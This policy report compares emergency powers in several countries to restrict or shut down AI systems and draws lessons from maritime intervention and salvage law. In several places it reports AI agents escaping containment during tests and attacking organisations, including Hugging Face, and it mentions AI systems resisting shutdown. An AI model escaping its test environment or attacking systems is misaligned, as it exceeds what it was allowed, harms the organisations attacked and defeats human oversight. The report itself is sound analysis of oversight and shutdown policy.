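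Australia's *Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Act 2021* limits the role of courts by adding Part 3A decisions to a schedule of decisions that companies can't challenge under the ordinary judicial review statute. Companies can still bring a constitutional challenge, but on narrower grounds. Parliament gets a report on each incident in which the department uses these powers, and the department must publish a yearly count of authorisations. No use of the powers appears to have become public, so the claim that they would work within hours is based only on the text of the legislation.

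Companies and officials in Australia see gaps in the Act. The *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Slay, 2026) drew on 50 written submissions, 89 survey responses and meetings with more than 600 people. Most respondents thought the Act unready for emerging threats, and Slay lists AI among the risks it does not explicitly address. Many respondents wanted it to cover AI services and the largest cloud companies by name. Slay also suggested that the government examine powers to intervene earlier.

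The government has since proposed changes to a separate power in section 32, which lets the minister give a company a security direction outside Part 3A. At present, the minister must first have an adverse security assessment of the company, negotiate with it in good faith, and normally allow 28 days for comments. The law firm Colin Biggers & Paisley (2026) says the changes aim to speed up responses, particularly in urgent situations. Section 32 would suit a developer with persistently bad security better than an attack in progress, such as a model attacking a bank.

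### The European Union: taking a model off the market

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities supervise most AI systems, but the European Commission, through its AI Office, has exclusive enforcement power over general-purpose models, according to JD Supra's *The EU AI Act*. These models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks.

Article 93 contains the Commission's strongest power. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request that a provider "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is "necessary and appropriate". It may also request measures to reduce a risk, but only after an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk across the Union. Although these are called requests, a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover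 or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can enforce a request only with a fine, and has no agency that could go into a data centre and stop the model itself.

These EU powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists among them demanding documents, evaluating models, requesting corrective measures and imposing fines. It also says that Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company blog post.

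The Commission has so far asked only for information. It sent its first formal requests to model providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman answered a question about OpenAI's agents by saying that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October, the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient.

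Anthropic received a request because one of its Claude models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In early December the European Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic and was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

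The Act may not cover what happened, because it exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned that reading. Even if the Commission is right, its argument supports a fine better than a shutdown. Withdrawing a model means taking it off the market, and OpenAI's internal prototype was never on the market. A recall also wouldn't reach the downloaded copies of a model like GLM-5.2.

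The procedure could be quick on paper. The Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting a measure, but does not have to. Providers also have the procedural rights set out in an older EU regulation on product safety checks, as a recital reproduced by Springlex (2024) confirms. That regulation gives a company at least ten working days to comment, except in urgent cases. In practice, the limit is staffing. Stan (2026) counted 36 staff in the unit that evaluates models, and four and a half months after OpenAI's disclosure, the Commission was still reading the company's answers. Nothing in this record suggests it could act over a weekend, although some of that delay should not count against it because it had no powers until August.

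Article 79 gives a similar power over AI systems, as opposed to models, to national market surveillance authorities, which also take unsafe consumer products off the market. If an authority has good reason to think that a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it evaluates the system. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority can order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within a deadline the authority sets, of at most 15 working days. If the company does not comply, the authority can itself ban or withdraw the system. This power would suit a system such as a scheduling assistant sold to clinics.

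Two things currently weaken Article 79. According to 高, only eight member states had told the Commission their single point of contact by March 2026, although the deadline was August 2025. The EU has also postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, so until then there are fewer rules that a dangerous system could violate.

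The AI Act provides no compensation for a restriction, withdrawal or recall. A provider could sue for damages under EU general liability rules, but would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of law. If a request was lawful but turned out to be unnecessary, the provider would bear the loss unless it had a claim under European property rights.

### Britain: almost unlimited regulations, and a narrower bill

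British ministers could shut down an AI system at short notice in a serious enough emergency. Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Damage to human welfare includes loss of life and disruption to health services, communications or the supply of money. The regulations must be urgently needed, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. The King makes them on ministers' advice, or a senior minister makes them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay.

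The regulations can do nearly anything an Act of Parliament could do, including letting a minister give spoken orders. They lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. Courts can strike them down. The Act allows ministers to confiscate or destroy property "with or without compensation", so the minister who orders a shutdown would also decide whether the owner gets paid.

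But governments are reluctant to use such sweeping powers. Even in the Covid-19 pandemic, they passed a new Act rather than use Part 2. A model that was disabling hospitals would clearly meet the threshold for using Part 2, but a break-in at one technology company would fall far short of it.

Powers over communications companies have a lower threshold. Under section 132 of the Communications Act 2003, a minister can have Ofcom, the communications regulator, suspend a provider's network or service if the minister reasonably believes this is necessary for public safety, public health or national security. The provider gets a hearing afterwards. The section was meant for telephone and internet companies, so it would be better suited to cutting off a data centre's connection than to stopping a model. Ofcom can also make the suspended company compensate its customers, although a small host ordered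 to cut off somebody else's dangerous model might reasonably object to paying. None of the Australian or EU powers above deals with customer losses so directly.

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister can also give a telecommunications operator a secret national security notice, which may require it to help deal with an emergency. A judicial commissioner, a senior judge who reviews surveillance powers, must approve the notice. The Act requires ministers to arrange a contribution to operators' costs of complying, but not to compensate them for lost business.

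The UK Parliament has been considering a power closer to the Australian model. Part 4 of the *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) would let a minister give directions to companies and regulators when threats to computer networks put national security at risk. The UK Government's *Power to direct regulated entities* describes the purpose as "necessary and proportionate action" against imminent or live threats. Parliament was still debating the bill on 14 July 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

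The power would reach companies in regulated sectors such as energy, water, health and cloud computing. The bill adds data centres and larger managed service providers, which run other companies' IT. Building AI models would not by itself bring a company under the power. The minister could therefore direct the company hosting a model more easily than the developer, who understands the model better. An amendment that would have added a specific AI shutdown power failed.

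### Japan: entering the attacking server

Japan's active cyber defence legislation, which its parliament passed in May 2025, focuses on the computer used in an attack, while most of these laws focus on the company in trouble. It amended the law on police duties to let specially designated officers act against such a computer if leaving it alone could cause serious harm to life, health or property. They can order whoever manages the computer to deal with the threat, or enter it over the network and disable the hostile program themselves. The legislation gave the government up to 18 months, until November 2026, to bring this power into force.

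In Japan, an independent commission must approve each operation in advance, but in an emergency the police may act first and notify the commission afterwards. If the server is abroad, the police must consult the foreign minister. The prime minister can also bring in the Self-Defence Forces against especially sophisticated and organised attacks from outside the country.

In a similar attack on Japanese hospitals, officers could log into a machine like the Modal customer's and delete the agents' code without finding the developer first. The model itself would keep running elsewhere, as it would after an FBI warrant. Japan's separate AI law, also from May 2025, lets the government investigate and advise but not order a shutdown.

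The owner of a server used in an attack is often a victim too. Japan's cyber defence legislation has no scheme to compensate that owner if an operation damages data unrelated to the attack. The State Redress Act covers wrongful acts by officials, so it would help the owner if the police were careless, but probably not if they acted properly.

### China: several ways to order a stop

Chinese officials could use more than one law to intervene in private AI systems. The Cybersecurity Law lets authorities require network operators to remove security risks during an incident, and lets the State Council, China's cabinet, approve temporary restrictions on network communications in a particular area. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets local governments ban the use of equipment and suspend business activities that could make a disaster worse. The disasters it lists are mostly physical,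 including accidents and epidemics, but it would cover an AI system that caused a large industrial accident.

China's AI-specific rules are narrower. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* (2023) let regulators order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. If the service is foreign, the internet regulator can have other agencies block it. The measures do not cover models that a company has not offered to the public in China, so they would not apply to a model's escape during an internal test, and the EU's AI Act may not either. Officials would use the cybersecurity and emergency laws instead.

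China also has emergency plans, which organise a response without creating new powers over companies. The 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents sorts them into four levels and sets up a national command for the most serious. The general emergency plan, revised in early 2025, mentions AI security among the risks authorities must prepare for.

China's Emergency Response Law is clearer about compensation than most of its foreign counterparts. A government that requisitions equipment or premises must return them afterwards and pay fair and reasonable compensation for the requisition and any damage. The law does not provide similar compensation for a company that has to stop operating. Companies can ask for an administrative review or sue, but a Chinese court is unlikely to question the State Council's decisions in an emergency.

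### The powers compared

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Permitted act | Review | Who gets paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, action direction | Serious incident affecting critical infrastructure, and a company unwilling or unable to respond | Home affairs minister | Order to do or stop something, for up to 20 days, renewable | Constitutional challenge; report to a parliamentary committee | The owner, if the state acquires property |
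| Australia, intervention request | The same, for cyber incidents only, if a direction would not work | The same minister, with the prime minister and defence minister | Signals Directorate alters, deletes, disconnects or removes | The same | The owner, if the state acquires property |
| EU, Article 93 | "Necessary and appropriate" | European Commission | Request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, backed by fines | EU courts | Nobody |
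| EU, Article 79 | An AI system that poses a risk and breaks the Act | National authority | Order to correct, withdraw or recall; then a ban | National courts; the Commission, if another state objects | Nobody |
| Britain, Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister | Almost anything, for up to 30 days | Parliament within seven days; courts | Whoever the regulations name |
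| Britain, Communications Act | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | Minister, through Ofcom | Suspension of a network or service | Hearing afterwards; then appeal | Customers, by the company, if Ofcom requires it |
| Britain, national security notice | National security | Minister, with a judicial commissioner | Order to a telecommunications operator | Commissioner, in advance | The operator, for part of its compliance costs |
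| Britain, cyber bill | Imminent or live threat to national security | Minister | Direction to a regulated company | Courts | Nobody |
| Japan, police powers | Computer used in a cyberattack that could cause serious harm | Designated police officers | Order to the computer's manager, or remote disabling | Independent commission, in advance unless urgent | Nobody, unless officials acted wrongfully |
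| China, Emergency Response Law | Disaster, accident or other public emergency | Local or national government | Ban on equipment, suspension of business, requisition | Administrative review; courts | The owner, for requisitioned property |
| China, generative AI measures | Serious violation, or refusal to correct one | Regulators | Suspension of a public AI service | Administrative review; courts | Nobody |

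## When may a coastal state act against a dangerous ship, and who pays?

A coastal state may act against a foreign ship on the high seas when an accident puts its coast in grave and imminent danger of serious pollution. It does not need the consent of the owner or of the flag state (the country that registered the ship), and it owes compensation only for damage it causes beyond what was reasonably necessary. Separate treaties make the shipowner, its insurer and the companies that receive oil by sea pay for the spill itself. Governments wrote both sets of rules after the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in March 1967.

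### Ten days on a reef

The *Torrey Canyon* hit the Seven Stones reef, 15 miles west of Land's End, on 18 March 1967 with some 117,000 tons of crude oil on board. Barracuda Tanker Corporation, a Bermudian company, owned the ship, which was registered in Liberia and chartered by BP. The reef was outside British territorial waters, on the high seas, where normally only the flag state (here, Liberia) has authority over a ship. Britain therefore had no clear legal right to intervene.

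The navy began spraying detergent on the oil within 12 hours, but ministers left the ship to its owner, whose Dutch experts insisted they could save it. The navy minister, Maurice Foley, said there was "no question" of deliberately destroying it (Rares 2017, *Ships that Changed the Law*). Leaving the ship to its owner was reasonable at the time. According to *A Brief Chronology of 'Torrey Canyon' Events*, compressed air and the coming spring tides might have lifted the tanker off the rocks, and on 22 March the government convened a committee of scientists to plan for a failed salvage. Thick oil reached the beaches on 25 March. The ship broke its back the next evening, and aircraft bombed it from 28 to 30 March.

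By then most of the oil had escaped. By the chronology's estimates, 48,000 tons had leaked by the afternoon of 26 March and another 40,000 to 50,000 tons poured out when the ship broke, leaving 19,000 to 29,000 tons to burn. But bombing earlier might have been worse. The government's statement in Hansard, the official record of Parliament (*HC Deb 04 April 1967 vol 744 cc38-54*, 1967), describes a failed attempt to set fire to a patch of floating oil. An attack on the third day could therefore have released the nearly 90,000 tons still on board with no way to burn them.

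Britain offered no detailed legal justification for the bombing, and nobody protested. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, later cited the case as an example of necessity. But when a leaseholder on an English island claimed for damage to plants and animals, the shipowner's lawyers blamed the government, arguing that its bombing had released most of the oil. Their claim is inconsistent with the figures in the chronology, but any state that intervenes in an accident can expect this defence.

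Getting money from the owner took more than two years and some luck. Its other ships could avoid Britain, but in July 1967 one entered Singapore harbour to collect two coils of wire rope, and a court bailiff arrested it within minutes. The owner had to provide a £3 million bond to get it back. The owner also asked a New York court to limit its liability to $50, according to the attorney general's statement to the Commons, recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 23 October 1967 vol 751 c1337* (1967). American law based the limit on the value of what was left of the wrecked ship, which was little more than a lifeboat.

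The owner and charterers eventually paid Britain and France £3 million, split equally, and offered private claimants up to £25,000 more, without ever admitting liability. The two governments had put their claims at about £6 million, according to the attorney general's statement in Hansard's *HC Deb 11 November 1969 vol 791 cc199-206* (1969). The owner claimed a right to limit its liability according to the ship's tonnage, which would have left about £750,000 for all the claimants. Rares puts the limit in England at about £1.75 million. Both figures are less than a third of the governments' claims. Britain had spent about £3.4 million of public money, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 04 April 1978 vol 390 cc161-2WA* (1978), so its £1.5 million share covered 44 per cent and taxpayers paid the rest.

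### The Intervention Convention of 1969

On the day the attorney general announced the settlement, a conference in Brussels was already negotiating two treaties to prevent a repeat, one on the power to act and one on payment. The treaty on the power to act came into force in May 1975, according to IMO's *International Convention Relating to Intervention on the High Seas*, a summary by the UN's shipping agency. Its full text appears in a schedule to the Office of Legislative Drafting and Publishing's *Protection of the Sea (Powers of Intervention) Act 1981* (1981), the Australian statute that implements it.

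Article I allows a coastal state to act only after a maritime casualty, such as a collision, a stranding or another event that damages a ship or is about to. The casualty must create "grave and imminent danger" of oil pollution to the state's coastline or related interests, which include fishing, tourism and public health, and the state must reasonably expect "major harmful consequences". The state may act before any oil escapes, but not against a tanker that is merely in poor condition. Warships and other government ships on non-commercial service are exempt.

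Before acting, Article III requires the state to consult the flag state and other affected states, notify anyone it knows to have an interest, and take their views into account. The state may also consult independent experts from a list that IMO keeps. None of these parties can veto the action. In "cases of extreme urgency" the state may skip these steps and act at once, as long as it tells everyone concerned without delay afterwards. A government would need this exception if a drifting tanker were two hours from its beaches. Britain would hardly have needed it in 1967, when it had ten days to consult Liberia.

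Under Article V, the measures must be proportionate to the damage the state has suffered or faces, and must stop once they have worked. The state has to consider how severe and how likely the damage is, how likely the measures are to succeed, and how much damage the measures could cause. On 19 March 1967, these factors weighed against bombing because the ship was valuable, rescue looked possible and most of the oil was still on board. Nine days later, the wreck was worth almost nothing, so the government risked little by bombing it, even if the bombs failed.

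Under Article VI, a state that breaks the convention must compensate for damage caused by "measures which exceed those reasonably necessary". If a navy sank a damaged tanker worth $50 million that a tug could have towed to safety, and the tow and repairs would have cost the owner $10 million, the state would owe the other $40 million. If sinking the tanker had been the only safe choice, the state would owe nothing under this article, even though the owner lost the ship.

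Disputes that negotiation can't settle go to conciliation and then to a panel of three arbitrators, whose award is final. The wording leaves it to governments to start this process, so an owner may depend on its flag state to take up the case. The process is also slow, since the conciliators alone can take a year to make a recommendation.

In 1973 governments extended the convention to an agreed list of substances other than oil. A state can also intervene over an unlisted substance, but it has to prove that the substance could reasonably have posed a danger comparable to the listed ones. This is a sensible way to deal with hazards nobody has thought of yet, because the state can still act at once but has more to prove afterwards.

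The convention governs what states may do to each other's ships, but a government needs its own statute to give orders to companies. Australia's is unusually thorough. It lets the Australian Maritime Safety Authority move a ship, take control of it or, with a minister's approval, destroy it. The Authority can address an order to "the owner" without knowing who that is, and can serve it on the ship's master. It can also give orders to outsiders, such as the owner of a nearby tug or a supplier of services, and can temporarily release people from conflicting contracts. Outsiders who serve the shipowner under such an order can recover their reasonable expenses from the shipowner. Breaching an order is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

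### The later wording in Article 221

Article 221 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea covers the same power. It allows a state to take measures "proportionate to the actual or threatened damage" after a maritime casualty that may reasonably be expected to have major harmful consequences. The article omits the words "grave and imminent" and the steps for consultation. It also applies anywhere beyond the territorial sea, because the convention created exclusive economic zones, which extend up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and are no longer part of the high seas.

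This gives a government a weak argument that it may now act earlier than the 1969 threshold allowed, because Article 221 only preserves a right that states already have under customary law and other treaties.

The 1982 convention is clearer about payment. Article 232 makes a state liable for measures that are unlawful or "exceed those reasonably required in the light of available information", and requires it to let claimants sue in its own courts. Because the test depends on the information available at the time, if officials reasonably believed that a tanker was about to break up, the owner could not win by showing that divers later found it sound. The 1969 wording leaves more room for that argument.

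### Who pays for the oil

The second Brussels treaty, now in a 1992 version, made the shipowner strictly liable for oil pollution, so Britain would not have had to prove that the captain was careless. IOPC Funds (2025), the intergovernmental bodies that compensate for tanker spills, list the exceptions: war or a grave natural disaster, sabotage by a third party, and a government's failure to maintain lights or other navigational aids. Claimants generally may not sue the crew, the charterer, the operator or anyone who helps to contain the spill. Claimants therefore know whom to sue, and rescuers need not worry about being held liable if their attempt fails.

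In return, the owner's liability is capped. The treaty texts in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025) set the cap in Special Drawing Rights (SDR), an International Monetary Fund unit of account worth about $1.33 in April 2025. The cap is SDR 4.51 million for a ship of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus SDR 631 for each further ton, up to a maximum of SDR 89.77 million, or about $119 million. An owner loses the cap by causing the damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that it would probably result. Any ship carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil as cargo must have insurance up to its cap, and victims can claim directly from the insurer. Under that rule, Britain could have claimed from the insurer without waiting for a sister ship to stop for supplies.

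The oil industry pays for damage above the cap. The 1992 Fund collects money from companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a year, and brings the total available for one spill to SDR 203 million. A Supplementary Fund, which countries may join, raises the total to SDR 750 million, or almost $1 billion. The 1992 Fund also pays when the owner is exempt from liability or bankrupt, with a few exceptions such as war.

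The *Torrey Canyon* measured 61,263 gross tons, according to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*, so under today's formula its owner's cap would be:

4,510,000 + (61,263 − 5,000) × 631 = SDR 40,011,953, or about $53 million.

Adjusted for inflation since 1967, the two governments' £6 million claim would be very roughly £100 million, or about SDR 100 million. The table shows, in millions of SDR, how that loss and one three times as large from the same ship would be divided.

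| Who pays | Ceiling for one spill | Loss of 100 | Loss of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipowner and insurer | 40 for this ship | 40 | 40 |
| 1992 Fund | 203, including the owner's share | 60 | 163 |
| Supplementary Fund | 750, including both shares above | 0 | 97 |

Britain and France would have recovered all their spending instead of half, as long as it was reasonable. In the larger spill, victims in a country outside the Supplementary Fund would share SDR 203 million, and each would receive about 68 per cent of their established claim.

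The definition of pollution damage includes the cost of preventive measures, which are reasonable steps that anyone takes after an incident to prevent or limit the pollution. A grave and imminent threat of pollution counts as an incident, so a government that pumps out a stranded tanker can recover its costs even if no oil reaches the sea. The definition also includes further damage that the preventive measures cause. In 1967 fishermen in the Isles of Scilly worried that the detergent used on the oil would harm their crabs and lobsters. Under the present rules they could have claimed for damage from the detergent as well as from the oil.

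An owner that voluntarily spends money or sacrifices property to prevent pollution can claim its reasonable costs, and this claim ranks equally with everyone else's, but an owner has no such right if the state destroys its ship against its will. Owners therefore have some reason to act before the government does, although the cap means that an owner can still save money by waiting and letting the Fund pay. Salvage law separately governs the payment of professional rescuers.

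By 2025 the IOPC Funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid out about $1 billion, but payment has not always been quick enough. In the IOPC Funds' *Revision of Maximum Amount of Compensation Available Under the 1992 Conventions* (2000), the British delegation observed that the system had worked after two large spills in the 1990s because states, insurers and private companies advanced money to claimants in financial difficulty. Governments then agreed to raise the compensation limits by about half.

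### One official with the final decision

In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and lost about 72,000 tonnes of oil. Britain had the legal powers it needed by then. But too many people were involved, including the owner, insurers, salvors, local groups and politicians, according to Maritime Journal's *UK marks 25 years of life and vessel-saving SOSREP*.

A review by Lord Donaldson, a retired senior judge, recommended leaving operations to one trained official. Ministers could expect to be kept informed and might have to answer to Parliament later, but during the operation they "must stand aside, and be seen to stand aside", as quoted in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 December 2002 vol 396 cc814-5W* (2002). The government created the post of Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention in 1999.

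The Representative uses the minister's powers by delegation. These include the power to give "safety directions" to ships in trouble, according to *Secretary of State's power to give safety directions* (2025), a guide by the law firm Ashfords. According to HM Coastguard's *What is the Secretary of State's Representative for Maritime Salvage and Intervention?*, the Representative alone makes the final decision in a national maritime emergency and has powers over ships that extend to the edge of Britain's exclusive economic zone. The Representative works for the Maritime and Coastguard Agency, and so is much less independent than a judge. That independence depends on ministers keeping to the convention that they don't interfere.

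The convention is tested most when the right decision looks terrible on television. In January 2007 a storm in the Channel cracked the hull of the container ship *MSC Napoli*. The crew abandoned it, and tugs set out to tow it to Portland. When the hull got worse, the Representative, Robin Middleton, had them run the ship aground off Branscombe, on a protected part of the Devon coast. Containers washed up on the beach, and crowds carried off the contents, including new motorcycles. But the ship did not break up in deep water, and salvors pumped out most of its fuel.

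A minister who represented a Devon constituency might well have sent the *Napoli* elsewhere. In November 2002, Spain ordered the damaged tanker *Prestige* away from its coast. The tanker broke in two at sea within a week, and its oil reached beaches from Portugal to France. Experts still disagree about whether moving it to a sheltered bay would have worked better. The *Napoli* was also an easier case legally because it was registered in Britain, so Britain had no foreign flag state to consult.

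### Applying the rules to AI

The maritime trigger would be useful for AI mainly because it distinguishes accidents from defects. The breakout of OpenAI's agents from a test in July 2026 is a fair equivalent of a maritime casualty, although the theft of a few repositories and credentials might not count as "major harmful consequences". A similar break-in at a hospital network surely would. The Commerce Department, by contrast, acted against Anthropic in June over a weakness in a model's safeguards, before anything had gone wrong.

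Article 219 of the 1982 law of the sea convention sets a different rule for that situation. States must stop an unseaworthy ship from leaving port if it threatens the marine environment, and let it go once the owner has fixed the fault. The June episode went much the same way, with Anthropic's models returning once the company had strengthened their safeguards. The difference is that Article 232 also covers detentions in port, so a shipowner could sue if the state held the ship for longer than it reasonably needed to.

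The best idea in this body of law is that a state must pay afterwards for harm caused by going further than reasonably necessary, and the American powers used so far have no equivalent. Under a rule like Article 232, a court would ask what officials knew on 12 June and whether a narrower order would have dealt with the danger. If blocking some coding requests would have been enough, the government would owe Anthropic for the sales it lost because everything else was suspended too. If officials reasonably thought that only a full suspension was safe, the government would owe nothing, even if Anthropic later proved them wrong.

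The stronger objection to this rule is that it is hard on blameless owners. A shipowner has at least chosen to send oil to sea, but a small company whose unsecured machine became a base for someone else's AI agents would bear its whole loss if shutting down the machine was reasonable. A weaker objection is that officials who fear a large bill will hesitate. Britain hesitated for ten days over the *Torrey Canyon* without any such rule, which is some evidence against this. A test based on available information also protects officials who make honest mistakes, and a state can usually bear the damages more easily than a disaster.

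Britain's single official would suit AI too, because AI incidents develop quickly. Australia's most intrusive cyber power needs the agreement of three ministers, which is hard to arrange during an attack. An AI equivalent of the Representative could cut off access or pause a system on their own authority, and need a minister's approval only to delete a model's weights permanently, just as the Australian Maritime Safety Authority needs approval to sink a ship. Finding the right person might be harder than writing the statute, because few governments have anyone with experience of stopping an AI system that is resisting, whereas the Representative can draw on a coastguard that regularly handles shipping casualties.

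AI models have no equivalent of a flag state, because nobody registers them. If a copy of China's GLM-5.2 caused an emergency while running on an American company's rented servers in Ireland, it is unclear whether a threatened government should consult Beijing, Washington or Dublin. AI also has no equivalent of the high seas. The 1969 convention lets a state act where no other state has territory, but every data centre on land is in some country's territory. A British official could not rely on the convention to break into a server in Virginia, just as the navy could not have bombed a tanker in a French harbour.

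The *Torrey Canyon* was also visible on a charted rock, and its cargo could spill only once. Hugging Face had no comparable view of the agents attacking it in July. Australia's approach of addressing an order to an unnamed owner would help a little, since officials could send the order to whoever controlled the one machine they had found, but it would not help them find the others.

The payment rules are harder to copy for AI because they depend on a long record of accidents at sea. Insurers know roughly how often tankers run aground, and a ship's tonnage roughly indicates how much oil it could spill. The record of serious AI incidents covers only a few months, and there is no equivalent of tonnage for estimating how much damage a model could do. The computing power used to train a model is a poor substitute, because a small model with access to a bank's payment system could do more damage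 than a large one that only answers questions.

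## How does salvage law pay for a rescue?

States use compulsion when they intervene against a dangerous ship, while salvage law brings help by offering strangers money. A volunteer who saves a ship or its cargo from danger at sea earns a reward from the owners of whatever survives. The owners normally owe the reward only if the rescue succeeds, and never more than the saved property is worth. Under an exception dating from the 1980s, rescuers also earn payment for working on a ship that threatens the environment, even if the ship is lost. This exception is the most useful part of salvage law for AI, since stopping a dangerous model may well mean destroying it.

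### No cure, no pay

Governments adopted the current salvage treaty in April 1989, and it came into force in July 1996. Article 12 of the *1989 International Convention on Salvage* (Centre for International Law, 1989) gives a rescuer, or salvor, a right to a reward for work with "a useful result". A company that spends $2 million pumping out a ship therefore earns no reward if the ship sinks with all its cargo.

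Volunteers in this sense are often professionals, but they must have had no existing duty to do the work. Article 17 rules out payment for work already required by a contract made before the danger arose. A tug under contract to tow a ship earns no reward for towing it, but might earn one for putting out a fire on board. Salvors can also sign a contract once the ship is in trouble. About a third of salvage operations used Lloyd's Open Form, a standard contract from the London insurance market, according to *The Development of Environmental Salvage and Review of the Salvage Convention 1989* (Bishop, 2018). An arbitrator can set the price afterwards, so the parties don't have to negotiate it during the emergency.

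Article 13 lists ten criteria for the reward, without fixed weights. Three concern the result: the value of the property saved, the degree of danger and the measure of success. Four concern the salvor's contribution: its skill, its time and expenses, its promptness and the risks it ran, including the risk of being sued. Two more cover the availability and readiness of equipment, because the owner of a tug that earns money only in emergencies also has to cover its costs in idle months. The tenth, added in 1989, is the salvor's skill in preventing environmental damage.

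The reward is usually a small share of the value of what the salvor saved. In 2025, members of the International Salvage Union, the salvors' trade body, earned on average 7 per cent of the saved value in Open Form cases, according to the union's *ISU salvage industry statistics 2025*. If a salvor saved a ship worth $30 million and cargo worth $20 million, 7 per cent would be $3.5 million. The owners pay in proportion to the value of their property, so the shipowner would owe $2.1 million and the cargo owners $1.4 million. The salvor can demand security for its claim and keep the ship in port until it receives that security.

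People owe nothing to a salvor who saves their lives. Under Article 16, someone who saved lives can only claim a fair share of what the salvors earn for saving property or protecting the environment.

An owner can turn a salvor away, but Article 19 denies payment only if the prohibition was "express and reasonable". A salvor who finds an abandoned ship can therefore save it without asking and still claim payment. Refusing help is reasonable if the captain's own tugs are an hour away, but probably not if the ship is drifting onto rocks and the captain refuses all help to avoid the fee.

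### When the ship is worthless

This system failed when a ship was worth very little but could still ruin a coast. Under the previous treaty, from 1910, a salvor who towed a damaged tanker away from a sensitive shore but lost the ship and cargo got nothing, according to IMO's *International Convention on Salvage*. Governments added to the problem by refusing to let leaking ships into port. In 1978 Britain kept out the tanker *Christos Bitas*, which later sank in the Atlantic. The next year, Caribbean authorities told salvors to tow the *Atlantic Empress* 300 miles out to sea, where it exploded and sank.

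Bishop, who has represented the salvors' union, writes that salvors in such cases did not even recover their expenses. De la Rue and Anderson (*Environmental Salvage*, 2012) reply that the salvors lost no money on either of those ships and received a voluntary payment for the *Atlantic Empress*. Anderson worked for a P&I club, a mutual insurer of shipowners' liabilities, so both accounts come from interested parties. But both sides agree that salvors had begun to face a new risk of being stopped before they could earn a reward.

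The first remedy was a 1980 revision of Lloyd's Open Form, which guaranteed salvors of laden tankers their expenses plus up to 15 per cent, even if they failed. Article 14 of the 1989 convention extended this "special compensation" to any ship that threatens damage to the environment. The salvor can recover its expenses, and if it prevents or limits the damage, a tribunal can add up to 30 per cent of those expenses, or up to 100 per cent if it considers that fair and just. Bishop traces the two limits to the treaty conference, where some delegations insisted on 30 per cent and others on 100.

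Special compensation tops up the ordinary reward and does not replace it. Suppose that a salvor spends $10 million on a leaking tanker, keeps most of the oil off the beaches, and saves so little property that its ordinary reward is $4 million. With an uplift of 30 per cent:

Special compensation: $10 million × 1.30 = $13 million

Payable on top of the reward: $13 million − $4 million = $9 million

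The owners of the ship and cargo share the $4 million, and their property insurers usually pay it. The shipowner alone owes the $9 million, which its P&I club covers. Without special compensation, the salvor would have lost $6 million on a successful clean-up. If it had failed to protect the coast, it would still have received $10 million in total and broken even.

The uplift is harder to earn than the expenses. London arbitrators have awarded expenses where a salvor reasonably perceived a threat, but they require proof that substantial damage would have happened without the salvage before they award the uplift. Bishop describes a small ship that ran aground in northern Scotland and leaked 30 tonnes of gas oil without causing harm. The salvors removed the remaining 45 tonnes and got their expenses but no uplift, because the first leak suggested that a second would also have been harmless.

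### The Nagasaki Spirit

Britain's highest court considered the meaning of "expenses" in a case about a collision in the Malacca Strait. On 19 September 1992, the tanker *Nagasaki Spirit* collided with the container ship *Ocean Blessing*. About 12,000 tonnes of crude oil spilled and caught fire, and only two crew members from the two ships survived, according to the CMI Database, a collection of maritime judgments. The salvage company Semco took a week to put out the fire on the tanker. Malaysian police then ordered Semco to tow the tanker away from their coast, and Semco delivered it to its owners in Singapore in December.

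Article 14 allows a "fair rate" for the salvor's own equipment and staff. Semco argued that a fair rate includes some profit, and the first arbitrator took a similar view. One of Semco's tugs cost $1,990 a day to keep, averaged over the year, or $3,980 for each day it worked. The arbitrator allowed $16,000 a day for it. With a 65 per cent uplift, which Bishop calls the highest on record, special compensation came to S$12.6 million (Singapore dollars), S$3.1 million more than the ordinary reward. An appeal arbitrator cut the expenses and raised the ordinary reward, so no special compensation was due on top of it.

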